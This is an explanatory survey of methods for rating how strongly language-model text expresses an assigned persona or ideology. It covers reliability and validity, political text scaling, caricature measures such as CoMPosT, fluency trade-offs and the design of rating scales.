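# Rating how strongly language-model text expresses an identity, ideology or persona

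## What a rating of persona strength is

A rating of persona strength is a score for how strongly a text shows the kind of person a language model was told to write as. Researchers often collect these ratings from human or automated readers. For example, a researcher might tell a model to write three paragraphs on the minimum wage as a committed conservative. A rater who has not seen the instruction reads the text and a short definition of conservatism, then scores the text from 0 (no trace of conservatism) to 10 (the strongest possible expression of it).

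Persona conditioning means making a model write as a given kind of person or character. A prompt is the usual method, but researchers also fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) or alter their internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next word. The target identity is the identity, ideology, trait or character that the text should express, here "committed conservative". Expression strength is how strongly the text shows the target identity, as perceived by a rater who sees only the text and a definition. The rater may be a person or a judge, a language model prompted to score model-written text. A panel is a group of raters whose scores for the same texts the researcher combines.

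Persona instructions used in studies run longer than one line. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gives the model a political profile for a five-turn exchange and requires every premise, example and policy intuition to fit it. The prompt also forbids the model to announce its persona or describe itself with a political label. This helps raters, because they could otherwise give a reply that opens with "as a conservative" a high score for the label alone. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses second-person persona descriptions of 70 to 250 words that range in intensity from moderate to radical. The researcher sets that intensity in the instruction, but someone still has to read the resulting text to rate how strongly it expresses the persona.

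Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, express the distinction in symbols. A score *s*(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1, records how strongly the reply *y* to a question *x* expresses the persona. The instruction *c* does not appear in the score and enters only when they average *s* over the replies that the model would give to *x* under *c*. Their judge also rates the reply without the instruction, scoring it from 0 to 4 based on the question, the reply and a definition of the persona, with a list of things that do not count, such as being wordy or direct. The judge's input does not identify which of the competing methods produced the reply.

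### Why the instruction is not enough

Researchers rate the text, even though they know what the instruction was, because a model can receive an instruction and write much as it would have anyway. For example, a study might put moral dilemmas to "conservative personas" and "liberal personas" and find that both decide alike. The personas may really decide alike, or neither set of texts may have been noticeably conservative or liberal, in which case the study has only compared two sets of the model's ordinary answers. Any later claim about "conservative personas" depends on ruling out the second possibility. Ratings collected for this purpose before the main analysis serve as a manipulation check.

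*Persona Matters* (2026) reports results that are hard to interpret without a rating of persona strength. Its experiments altered models' activations to push them towards traits such as humorous or evil, and a separate judge graded the quality of their short answers from 0 to 1. The grades changed by an average of 0.172 in a small model, Qwen3-4B, and by 0.021 in the much larger Qwen3-32B, where none of the effects was significant. The larger model may have stayed out of character, or it may have written answers that were in character and still correct. A quality grade cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

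The opposite mistake is to assume that the persona has changed because the text has. Li and colleagues tried several methods of removing an impolite persona from a model. After one of them, the model reproduced much less of its original wording, and the longest matching stretch at the end of an answer fell from 22 percent of the answer's length to 4 percent. But the judge's average score for impoliteness barely moved, from about 3.8 to about 3.7 out of 4, because the model was still rude in other ways.

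### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which raters, or repeated ratings, give the same text the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the property the researcher says it measures. If two judges score a hundred texts for conservatism but both give higher scores to longer texts, a rambling essay by a moderate might get a 9 and two lines from a hardliner a 2. If the judges give every text the same score, and would do so again the next day, their ratings are perfectly reliable. The intraclass correlation, a common statistic for agreement between raters, would reach its maximum of 1. Yet the scores would have almost no validity, because they reflect length rather than conservatism. Adding a third judge with the same habit would make the agreement look more impressive without making the scores more valid.

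Length is only an example here, and may not be the most likely fault in a current judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges choose the better of two answers and found almost no relation between the verdict and the difference in length (correlations of about .01 at most). Scoring a single text for a persona is a different task, so persona judges may still be biased by length. The same experiments also found the general problem in another form. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs (reliability of at least .95) but favoured answers in one position. Their splits between the first and second answer differed from 50–50 by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

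In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three models to place 235 party manifestos on six issues. On most issues, the panel's averages correlated between .87 and .92 with the average placements in surveys of country experts. On decentralisation, the match with the experts was clearly worse, although the models' scores still correlated with one another. The researchers traced the mismatch to the manifestos by reading the summaries on which the models had based their scores. Nearly every manifesto favours some decentralisation, whereas the experts, who drew on everything they knew about the parties, had spread them across the whole scale.

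The models' scores probably missed something about where the parties stand, but they may well have been better estimates of what the manifestos contain than the experts' placements were. A score is valid only for a specific property, and expression strength is a property of the text. A rater who knows the author or has seen the instruction brings outside information into the score, which is why the instruction is hidden.

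Agreement with human raters is one check on validity, but the humans may be wrong too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a more direct check. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the property, and change when a minimal edit does. For the conservative text, adding neutral sentences should leave the rating at 7, and turning a firm objection to the minimum wage into a lukewarm one should lower it. The study tested seven judges in four domains. Among results with high stability, the average was .945 for staying the same and only .319 for responding to real changes. Even if none of those domains resembles persona rating, stability alone is weak evidence of validity there too, because a judge that gives nearly every text a 7 will look consistent.

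### What the score leaves open

The 7 describes three paragraphs and is not evidence that the model holds conservative beliefs or will tend to express them elsewhere. The same model may score near 0 without a persona instruction and high with one, as Li and colleagues' notation allows. Similarly, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses judges to rate dialogue for the Big Five, the five broad traits of standard personality research, and presents the results as estimates of perceived expression, not as the model's "true" personality.

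Self-report, meaning a model's own answers to a questionnaire about itself, is a separate measurement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports did not match how the models behaved. In the same study, human and judge ratings of behaviour did not always agree either. Over 300 samples, average human and average judge ratings correlated .60 for guardedness and only .14 for deference. Ratings of some traits therefore depend considerably on who does the rating, which is another reason to distinguish between raters perceiving a trait and the model having it.

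A high score also doesn't show that real conservatives write this way. The rater compares the text with a definition, and probably with a private idea of what conservatives sound like. A text that works gun rights, churchgoing and the national debt into three paragraphs on the minimum wage might get a 10 because it is so exaggerated that hardly anyone would write it. Such text is a caricature, which makes a persona recognisable by exaggerating its supposed typical features. Agreement between raters is little evidence against caricature. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three human annotators repeated a judge's scoring of "persona embodiment fidelity" on a sample of 100 paired cases. The paper suggests that the assigned persona helps by giving raters an explicit reference point. But that reference point is a description of a person, so a researcher who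 wants to know whether the text resembles what such people write needs to compare it with some of their writing.

### Origins in the scaling of political texts

Readers were placing texts on scales long before language models existed. Political scientists used manifestos to work out where parties stood. In the Manifesto Project, a single expert assigned every sentence of each manifesto to one of 56 categories, for nearly 4,000 manifestos issued since 1945. Cheaper methods counted words, first with fixed dictionaries and later with statistical models of word frequency. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, faults both for missing context. They also measured intensity poorly. Benoit and De Marchi's team compares a line from *Das Kapital*, in which capital lives vampire-like by sucking living labour, with a promise by the British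 Liberal Democrats of an independent review of the living wage. Both are pro-worker, and although any reader can tell that the first is further left, a word count struggles to detect the difference.

In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues had many people read 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos, first small teams of experts and then 1,488 online workers from 49 countries. The readers decided whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and placed it on a five-point scale, which ran from very left to very right for economic policy. The workers saw the sentences in random order and without the name of the manifesto. Individual readings were noisy even among the experts. When six of them read the same sentences, they agreed unanimously on the policy area for only about 35 percent. But averaged over whole manifestos, the experts'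 scores correlated .91 with independent expert surveys on economic policy and a little over .8 on social policy, and the crowd's averages closely followed the experts'. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all point the same way, like those of the two judges who reward length.

In 2023 researchers began putting the same question to language models. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave a model one tweet or manifesto sentence at a time and asked it to place the text between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). The model could give no score to text without relevant content. The result is a stance score, which gives a text's direction and distance from the midpoint between two opposed poles. To score a senator or a party, they averaged the scores of the individual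 texts. Estimates from their best models correlated above .90 with expert coding of manifestos, crowd ratings and senators' roll-call votes. The most expensive model cost $1.50 for 900 tweets, compared with £1,626 for the human raters, which partly explains why the method spread.

These results carry over to persona strength less well than the overall correlation suggests. The texts were by human politicians, and the benchmarks were mostly averages. For the tweets, the benchmark was the mean rating of about 20 people who had seen only the text. That mean was highly reliable (.92), but two people picked at random correlated only about .55 with each other. Much of the high correlation also comes from telling Democrats from Republicans. Scores from GPT-4o, one of the best models, correlated .92 with the crowd's average overall, but only .68 among Democrats and .66 among Republicans. Rating persona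 strength is closer to the within-party task, since every text in a batch may be conservative and the rater must judge how conservative each one is. Le Mens and Gallego advise against skipping validation in new settings.

O'Hagan and Schein (2024) took an early step towards rating text written by models in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, first presented in 2023. They asked a model to write the policy positions that a lawmaker with a given ideological score, such as +3 on a scale from −10 to +10, might support on a given issue. A second model then scored the text. Across 18 issues, its scores fitted the requested ones surprisingly well. This is nearly the minimum-wage case from the start of this section. Unlike the senators in the earlier work, however, an invented lawmaker has no voting record, so the only check was whether the second model's score matched the one given to the first. Two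 models with the same stereotype of a conservative would pass this check even if the stereotype were inaccurate.

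## Deciding which property of the text to score

A rater who scores a text from 0 to 10 for conservatism needs to know what earns a higher number. The question "How strongly does this express conservatism?" has at least five reasonable readings:

- Direction: which side the text takes.
- Intensity: how firmly it commits to that side.
- Recognisability: how easily a reader who doesn't know the persona could name it.
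- Faithfulness: how well the text fits the description that the model received, details included.
- Exaggeration: how far the text overdoes the features that people expect of such a person.

These often rise together, so raters may not notice that they are choosing between them. They come apart once the persona has some detail. Suppose the instruction describes a committed conservative who owns a hardware shop in a small town, speaks plainly, dislikes slogans and thinks that government favours big chains over shops like his. Here are three invented replies to a question about raising the minimum wage:

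- Shop text: "I have four people on the payroll. If Washington raises the minimum, the chain store by the highway will cover it and I'll have to cut somebody's Saturdays. I'd rather they left it alone."
- Rally text: "Wake up, patriots! The minimum wage is socialism. First they come for our paychecks, then our guns, our churches and our flag. God bless free enterprise!"
- Repeal text: "Congress should abolish the minimum wage this year and put nothing in its place. It stops two people making a deal they both want. No study of jobs or prices could justify that."

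| Property (0–10, except direction) | Shop text | Rally text | Repeal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | right | right | right |
| Intensity | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Recognisability as a conservative | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Faithfulness to the description | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Exaggeration | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The scores are invented too, and another reader might move any of them by a point or two. But each of the four numerical properties puts the texts in a different order. The repeal text is the most committed, yet a reader could easily take its author for a libertarian economist. The rally text's politics are obvious, but it is a poor match for a man who dislikes slogans. The shop text is mild, but it is the only one that gives a shopkeeper's reasons. A rater who had to give one score for "strength" would probably score the rally text highest. A researcher who used that score to choose between persona prompts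 would then keep the prompt that produced the least faithful text.

The properties also differ in what the rater needs to know. To score direction or intensity, the rater needs only the text and a definition of the two sides. Scoring faithfulness requires the full persona description, and scoring exaggeration requires some idea of what real small-town conservatives write. To test recognisability, the researcher has to hide even the name of the target identity and let readers guess it or pick it from a list. Readers may recognise some parts of a persona and miss others. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), which tested simulated patients for training counsellors, participants correctly identified a patient's gender and occupation but were inconsistent on ethnicity and personality type.

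Direction and intensity are easy to confuse in politics, where "very conservative" can describe either how far right a view is or how forcefully it is expressed. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) had two judges rate left-leaning and right-leaning answer options from 0 to 100 without seeing the opposing option. The two sides scored nearly the same on extremity (45.8 for left, 43.3 for right), emotional intensity (40.1 and 37.8) and assertiveness (77.6 and 77.4). Texts with opposite political leanings can therefore be almost equally intense. Intensity may also need more than one score, since these options were rated much more assertive than extreme.

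### One-ended and two-ended scales

A one-ended scale runs from absent to strong, like the 0-to-10 conservatism score. A two-ended scale runs between opposites, such as left and right, and produces a stance score. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, human raters used a single number from −3 to +3 to rate both which side of US politics a reply leaned towards and how strongly.

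A scale with two opposite ends can give the same middle score to very different texts. Four replies to a question about the minimum wage could all get a 0: a neutral explanation of how the law works, an account that gives both sides equal space, a reply from a writer who feels pulled both ways, and a recipe for soup. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) instructs its judge of US news texts to choose the midpoint when the evidence is absent, balanced, mixed, ambiguous or unclear, and to treat distance from the midpoint as intensity. That may be acceptable for sorting news, but it is a serious loss for someone checking a persona instruction, because the ambivalent reply may be a good portrait of a moderate, while the recipe means that the model ignored the question.

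Averaging makes scores on a single left-right scale even harder to interpret. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that an average lean of 0.00 can come from balanced replies or from left-wing and right-wing replies that cancel out. It also notes that some people combine elements of both poles, which a single scale can't represent.

Surveys that ask people about themselves have a similar problem. According to studies summarised in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), respondents choose a middle option when they moderately agree, when they are undecided and when they would rather not say. One of those studies found that a middle option improved validity on topics where many people are neutral and harmed it on polarising ones. Judges also may not place balanced text at the midpoint. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave a balanced control reply an average of 15.5,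 on a scale where clearly left-leaning and right-leaning replies averaged 50.1 and −62.3.

Letting raters decline to score a passage partly solves this problem. *Clash of Languages* (2026) used a scale from −2 to +2 and let raters answer "NA" when a passage was too unclear or unrelated to judge. It left those passages out of its correlations instead of counting them as neutral. An unrelated text such as a soup recipe therefore doesn't get a 0, but neutral, mixed and balanced passages still do.

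Another option is to replace the two-ended scale with separate one-ended scales for conservatism and progressivism. The neutral explanation would score 0 on both, while the balanced and ambivalent replies might score 5 on both. A conservatism scale alone can't distinguish a passionate case for a higher minimum wage from a neutral explanation of the law, because both score 0. When every text in a batch is supposed to be conservative, a one-ended strength score with a separate question about direction will usually be enough.

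### Caricature and the CoMPosT method

Neither kind of scale separates a strong expression of a persona from an exaggerated one. The best-known attempt to measure the difference is *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023). It measures individuation and exaggeration, based on an older definition of caricature in pictures as setting the subject apart from others and exaggerating it. *CoMPosT* is named after the context, model, persona and topic that define a simulation in its framework.

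The method compares three batches of text from the same model. For the conservative persona and the minimum wage, they would be:

1. The target texts, in which a conservative comments on the minimum wage.
2. The "person" texts, in which the prompt says only that "a person" comments on the minimum wage. They show how the model treats the topic by default.
3. The topic-free texts, in which a conservative comments and the prompt gives no topic. They show what the model writes when it has only the persona to go on.

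The first property to score is individuation, which is how accurately a classifier can tell the target texts from the "person" texts. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier trains on the embeddings of 80 percent of the texts and is then tested on the other 20 percent. If there are equal numbers of target and "person" texts, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The persona has then made no detectable difference, so the text can't be a caricature and the procedure stops.

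To measure exaggeration, the researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the topic-free texts ("persona words") and those significantly more common in the "person" texts ("topic words"). Each word gets a vector, the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting one average from the other gives a line that runs from topic to persona:

*V* = (average of the persona-word vectors) − (average of the topic-word vectors)

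They then calculate how closely each text's embedding points in the direction of *V*, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Let *a* be the average similarity for the target texts, *b* for the "person" texts and *d* for the topic-free texts. Then:

exaggeration = (*a* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

The score is 0 if the conservative discusses the minimum wage just as "a person" would, and 1 if the conservative writes as if no topic had been given. With invented values of *b* = −0.2, *d* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

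Cheng and colleagues applied this to GPT-4 with 15 personas, generating 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In interview-style prompts its average accuracy exceeded .95 for all of them, so individuation was useless for ranking personas there. Exaggeration varied more, and in simulated forum posts it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. When the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity, whereas the simulated "person" wrote about computers. Specific topics produced less caricature, so using them in prompts is an easy precaution.

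A caricature can get a high strength score because the material that pushes a text towards the persona end of *V* is also what a rater looks for when scoring conservatism. If a new prompt raises average strength from 6 to 9, you can't tell from the score whether the model has become a more convincing conservative or a cruder one.

An exaggeration score of 1 doesn't show how real conservatives write, because both ends of the line come from the model's own writing. The score also misses stereotypes that fit the topic. GPT-4's "woman" persona had low exaggeration scores, even though some of its texts were about vacuum cleaners and housework. Cheng and colleagues warn that a text without caricature by their measure may still be a poor simulation.

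### Comparing personas with real people

Later researchers have mostly built on the idea of caricature rather than the formula, though *Shachi* (2025), which introduces a framework for simulating groups of agents, reran the original forum set-up with GPT-3.5-turbo as a reproduction test. More usefully for raters, some studies now compare personas with the people they are supposed to represent.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate how 1,186 real X users replied to posts during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts as the user, given either only the user's political leaning or the user's biography and 30 past posts. A classifier labelled every reply as Democratic (−1), neutral (0) or Republican (+1). For a user with leaning *C*, a reply labelled *s* has a loss of |*C* − *s*| / 2, and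 consistency is 1 minus the average loss. If a Republican user writes six openly Republican replies and four neutral ones, the average loss is 0.2 and consistency is 0.8, whereas a model that sounds Republican in all ten replies scores 1.

The replies written with users' past posts in the prompt would look better on an ordinary strength scale. Nudo and colleagues treat values close to 1 as a sign of caricature, because real partisans don't declare their politics in every post. With past posts in the prompt, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were Republican about 95 percent of the time, up from 45 percent, but the share of neutral replies for neutral users fell from 71 to 13 percent. The models also overused obvious symbols. About 13 percent of the human posts contained emojis and 4 percent contained hashtags, compared with more than 49 percent of Mistral's replies. Some campaign hashtags,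 such as #MAGA, were up to 10 to 15 times as common in the models' output. A rater who counts such symbols as evidence of the persona will give higher scores to replies that overuse them.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced the exaggeration to particular lines in the persona description. They built personas from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and gave them a questionnaire before letting them interact on a simulated social network. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth, the gap between how personas with the full description rated their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than the respondents' gap. Deleting the lines about whom the persona "loves" and "hates" reduced the gap to the respondents' level.

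On that evidence the shorter persona looks accurate. But it still attributed nearly every good trait to its own party and nearly every bad one to the other, and this changed only when the researchers also deleted its party membership. The survey had no matching question about traits, so the true figure is unknown, though near-unanimity among real voters seems unlikely. These results are self-reports, not ratings of text, but they suggest that a persona can match people on one measure and exaggerate on another. A single comparison with human data therefore doesn't rule out caricature. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the description left political polarisation unchanged.

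### Manner and viewpoint

Faithfulness can also fail in a quieter way than caricature, when a text has the right voice and nothing of the person's outlook. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, from November 2026, scored three aspects of style separately:

- Register: whether tone, genre and technical vocabulary suit the task and audience.
- Persona embodiment: whether the reply reflects the perspective, experience and values of the assigned person, beyond a generic version of the role.
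- Consistency: whether the voice stays the same over a conversation of up to five turns.

The personas came from real users' requests and were mostly professional roles such as cardiologist. For each aspect, a language model wrote a short list of yes-or-no questions that fitted the request. The judge answered them, and the researchers converted the share of questions passed into a score.

Embodiment was the lowest of the three scores in all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 91 out of 100 for register, 89 for consistency and 68 for embodiment. Llama-3.3-70B had the widest gap between register (76) and embodiment (47). Qwen3.5-397B scored highest on embodiment, with 80, compared with 93 for register. It was also the judge, and the study's comparison with judges from other companies did not cover the style scores, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own text.

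Comparisons between aspects also need some caution, because the judge's rankings of replies matched those of the study's human annotators more closely for some aspects than for others. Rank correlations were .87 to .91 for embodiment, but only .37 to .48 for register and .36 to .69 for consistency. The researchers therefore use the register and consistency scores only descriptively. The strong agreement on embodiment supports its low scores, but how far the register scores exceed them is less certain.

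Even so, the pattern is a good reason to score manner and viewpoint separately. The hardware-shop owner might write, "Folks, this town was built on hard work, and hard work ought to pay. Raise the wage." This text has the right manner but the wrong policy. One rater might give it a 7 for conservatism because of the voice and another a 2 because of the conclusion, and a compromise of 4 or 5 would describe neither the voice nor the conclusion. The repeal text has the opposite problem, with a firmly conservative policy in a voice that could belong to a law professor. With two scores, the researcher can see which half of the instruction the model followed.

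### Reporting strength beside fluency

When researchers steer a model by altering its activations too strongly, the model may fill its text with the target idea and stop making sense. A judge who scores only how strongly the text expresses that idea may not lower the score for incoherence.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a judge give each steered reply three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the reply includes the target idea, the instruct score measures how closely it relates to the user's request, and the fluency score measures how readable it is. They first tried one prompt that covered both the request and the concept, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the request. They added the fluency score because a string of relevant fragments could otherwise score well even if a human reader would find it incoherent.

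The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

In one example, the target was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, which is close to a cheerful persona. Asked to explain natural selection, a model with a prompt describing the target compared it to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then explained it with birds' beaks. The judge gave the reply 1 for concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. The difference is larger when one part fails. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0 (the formula would divide by zero, and 0 is the value it approaches).

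Steering the model's activations towards the same target produced a stranger reply. It called natural selection "a resounding success" and then thanked the participants for their energy, as if reporting on a conference. The reply was full of positive sentiment but said very little about biology. Across all the methods that Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering steadily lowered the instruct score. When they steered the model's earlier layers, the concept score rose at first but then fell too.

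Ordinary prompting had the best average overall score, 0.89 out of 2. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features that researchers can turn up or down, scored 0.17. Some of that gap came from how the researchers chose features and settings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features with labelled data and tuned the steering strength for each one. Sparse autoencoders then scored close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, though prompting still scored highest.

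Text from prompted personas also needs a quality check. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, adding a persona to the prompt lowered the share of replies that met explicit requirements, such as word limits and compulsory keywords, by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. A fluency score alone could have missed this drop, because the replies may still have been fluent.

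The harmonic mean is useful for choosing a steering strength, but it is a poor substitute for the individual scores. A reply with too little of the persona (1, 2, 2) and an in-character reply that drifts off the question (2, 1, 2) both get 1.5. The combined score can also be too low for a faithful persona. If the instruction describes a toddler or a very drunk man, broken sentences are part of the character, but a judge using the usual definition of fluency will mark them down. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) followed AxBench in balancing concept against fluency but also reported fluency separately, which showed that it was low when the researchers steered a model's first layer. Persona studies can likewise report strength and fluency side by side for every prompt or steering setting.

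## Choosing a scale and writing the scoring instructions

A researcher who has decided to score how strongly texts express conservatism still has to choose the form of the answer. Six formats are in common use:

| Format | What the rater answers |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does this text express conservatism? |
| 1–5 | How strongly, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly)? |
| 0–100 | How strongly, from 0 (no trace) to 100 (as strongly as possible)? |
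| −10 to +10 | Where does this text stand between far left and far right? |
| Summed questionnaire | How far do ten statements, such as "The writer distrusts government spending", fit the text? |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two texts is more conservative? |

Yes/no questions are the easiest to answer consistently. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts decided whether a model's replies were politically neutral, then sorted the non-neutral ones into three categories of political lean. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached .72 for neutrality but only .65 for lean, just under the study's minimum of .67. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) favors yes/no questions for some criteria because even experts struggled to separate five levels. But yes/no answers don't record how strongly a text expresses a view. A mildly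 conservative text and a fiercely conservative one both get a yes, so a better persona prompt may not change the score.

A five-level scale shows finer differences between texts than a scale with fewer levels, but readers don't use it identically. The two English raters in *Clash of Languages* chose the same level for 62.1 percent of 95 passages and were within one level of each other for 89.5 percent. They mostly agreed on which side a text leaned toward but differed on how far. If careful readers are often one level apart on a five-level scale, the difference between a 67 and a 70 from one reader on a 100-point scale is probably not meaningful.

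The 0–100 scale is still useful for following gradual changes. In *PERSONA* (2026), three judges used it to rate Big Five traits while researchers steered a model's activations increasingly strongly, and all three gave rising scores. A scale from −10 to +10 suits ideologies because they have opposites. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* used one to measure how far replies moved left or right between conditions. This kind of scale makes little sense for a persona such as a hardware-shop owner, which has no opposite.

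Summed questionnaires come from psychology. One careless answer among ten has little effect on the total, and the separate answers show which items produced a score. But three paragraphs on the minimum wage don't cover most of the items on a conservatism questionnaire. Unless every item fits the topic, the highest total will probably go to a caricature.

In a pairwise design the rater never gives a number. The researcher calculates the scores afterwards, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength *z* and sets the probability that a rater picks text *i* over text *j* at:

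*P*(*i* over *j*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*ᵢ) + e^(*z*ⱼ))

If *z* is 1 higher for the first text, raters should pick it about 73 percent of the time. People tend to be more reliable when they compare pairs of texts than when they score texts one at a time. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is also true of LLM judges, using survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements and speeches in Congress. Comparing pairs worked better than taking the single scores the judges gave. But single scores were at least as good as pairs when the prompt included five example texts and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Comparing pairs also takes many judgments (100 texts make 4,950 pairs, though a sample is enough), and it gives only relative positions. Even if all 100 texts express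 the persona weakly, one will still come top, so a researcher who wants to know whether the persona worked at all has to include texts of known strength.

### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three rating scales with different number ranges. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and tested ratings of the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a statement, the ethics of a decision, the truthfulness of an answer, the quality of a summary, and the quality of a reply to instructions. The students waited about a week or more between scales and saw the items in a new order each time.

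The researchers then averaged the human scores and the judge scores for each item and compared the two averages. They used the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also counts consistently higher scores from one side as disagreement.

| Scale | Reliability of human panel | Reliability of judge panel | Human–judge agreement | Average gap, as percent of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
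| 0–5 | .957 | .944 | .853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | .941 | .950 | .805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | .953 | .947 | .840 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale has only a small lead over 0–100, and the lead disappears on some tasks. For sentence similarity, 0–100 gave the best agreement (.928, against .905 for 0–5). The 0–10 scale was more consistently weak, coming last on five of the six benchmarks, though it came first for replies to instructions. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the result compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show that six levels are enough.

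The judge panel was highly reliable overall, but its reliability varied widely between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the judges' reliability was .963 for toxicity but only .573 for summaries and .632 for replies to instructions. Reliability among the humans was high for all three tasks (.953, .930 and .899).

None of the six benchmarks rates personas, so applying the results to persona ratings is an inference. Toxicity rating is the closest in form because it also measures how much of one quality a text contains, and a crude partisan rant may be about as easy to score as an insult. Scoring a persona that shows only in the writer's reasons may be more like scoring a summary, a task on which the judges disagreed with one another. The pooled figure of .853 therefore doesn't indicate how much agreement to expect in a persona study.

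A test with newer judges seems to favour finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. They converted all scores to a 1–7 scale and compared them with the average rating of 10 to 15 people. The typical error, in points on the 1–7 scale, was .43 when the models rated from 0 to 100 and .51 when they rated from 1 to 7. Rounding probably explains some of the difference, because a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match a human average of 4.4. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing fractions. A short scale probably loses little if raters can use fractions, or if the researcher averages several raters.

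### Why rescaling does not make scores comparable

Converting a score to a common 0-to-1 range takes one line:

rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Rescaling turns both a 3 out of 5 and a 60 out of 100 into .6, but the two scores may not mean the same thing, because judges don't seem to form an exact judgement first and then convert it to the scale they are given. Li and colleagues compared each judge's rescaled scores across the three scales and found average agreement of .95 for toxicity but .74 for replies to instructions. For those replies, agreement between the scores from the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, was only .48.

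*Change the Number, Change the Answer* covered more designs, with five judges and 16 scales that differed in length and in whether they allowed fractions or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved the rescaled score by about a tenth of the scale on average. With the scale divided into thirds, about 20 percent of texts changed category. The figure was 13 to 15 percent for political leaning and 29 to 40 percent for toxicity, the only one-ended quality in the study. Persona strength is also one-ended, but one example isn't enough to show that this caused toxicity's higher figure.

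Negative numbers are the clearest problem, so a strength scale should start at 0. A neutral explanation of minimum-wage law, for example, should get a 0 on a conservatism scale from 0 to 10. A rater who sees a scale from −5 to +5 may also give it a 0, meaning "none", but that 0 is now the midpoint. After rescaling, the same text scores 0 on one scale and .5 on the other. Judges in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* apparently did this with toxicity, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a −3 to +3 scale inflated toxicity ratings by .31 points out of 7. In a 1991 survey experiment, people also used the lower half of a scale less when its numbers ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. They took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence.

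Judges also give some numbers especially often, and those numbers fall at different points on different scales. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, gave GPT-5-mini the same replies and criteria with 13 different number ranges, then tried more ranges to find out why the scores differed. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, which is equivalent to 80 out of 100. Its usual score on a 0–5 scale was 5, equivalent to 100. Scores also differed between more common scales. For replies to detailed instructions, when both scales were converted to 0–100, 20 percent of scores from the 0–10 scale differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points.

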